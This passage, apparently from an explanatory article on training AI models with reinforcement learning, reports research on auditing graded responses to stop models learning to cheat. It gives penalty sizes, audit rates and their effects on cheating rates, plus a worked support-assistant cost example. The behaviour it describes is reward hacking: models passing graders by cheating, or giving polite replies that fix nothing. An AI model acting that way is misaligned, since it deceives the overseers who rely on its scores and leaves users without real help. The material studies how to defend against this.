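The score for a detected cheat also matters. A pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. When the researchers gave detected cheats the same 0.5 as an ordinary failure, auditing the groups with the fewest passes left cheating at 46%. If every pass in a group is a cheat, that score makes all the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. A score of −2.5, as far below a failure as a pass is above it, trains the model away from cheating. With that score, the same auditing rule reduced cheating to 0.04%. Moya and colleagues'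 random audits probably succeeded because their correction was strong enough to outweigh the pressure to cheat, and their task was also much simpler.

Li and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much auditing is needed. Auditing 20% of passing responses was enough in the main coding task, but auditing 10% left cheating above 40% unless the researchers made the corrections larger. In a second task, auditing 28% kept accuracy on new problems within about two points of what a full audit achieved.

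Suppose the support assistant's grader marks 800 of 1,000 conversations as solved, and a person needs five minutes to check one. Checking all 800 takes about 67 hours, checking a third takes 22, and checking a fifth takes 13. These figures are optimistic for a real support team. GRPO needs several replies to the same customer, who can receive only one of them, so the checker would have to judge the others without knowing whether they would have worked. Li and colleagues' stronger check was also easy to run and reliable. If the support team's checkers tend to approve polite replies that fix nothing, training will push the assistant towards those replies.
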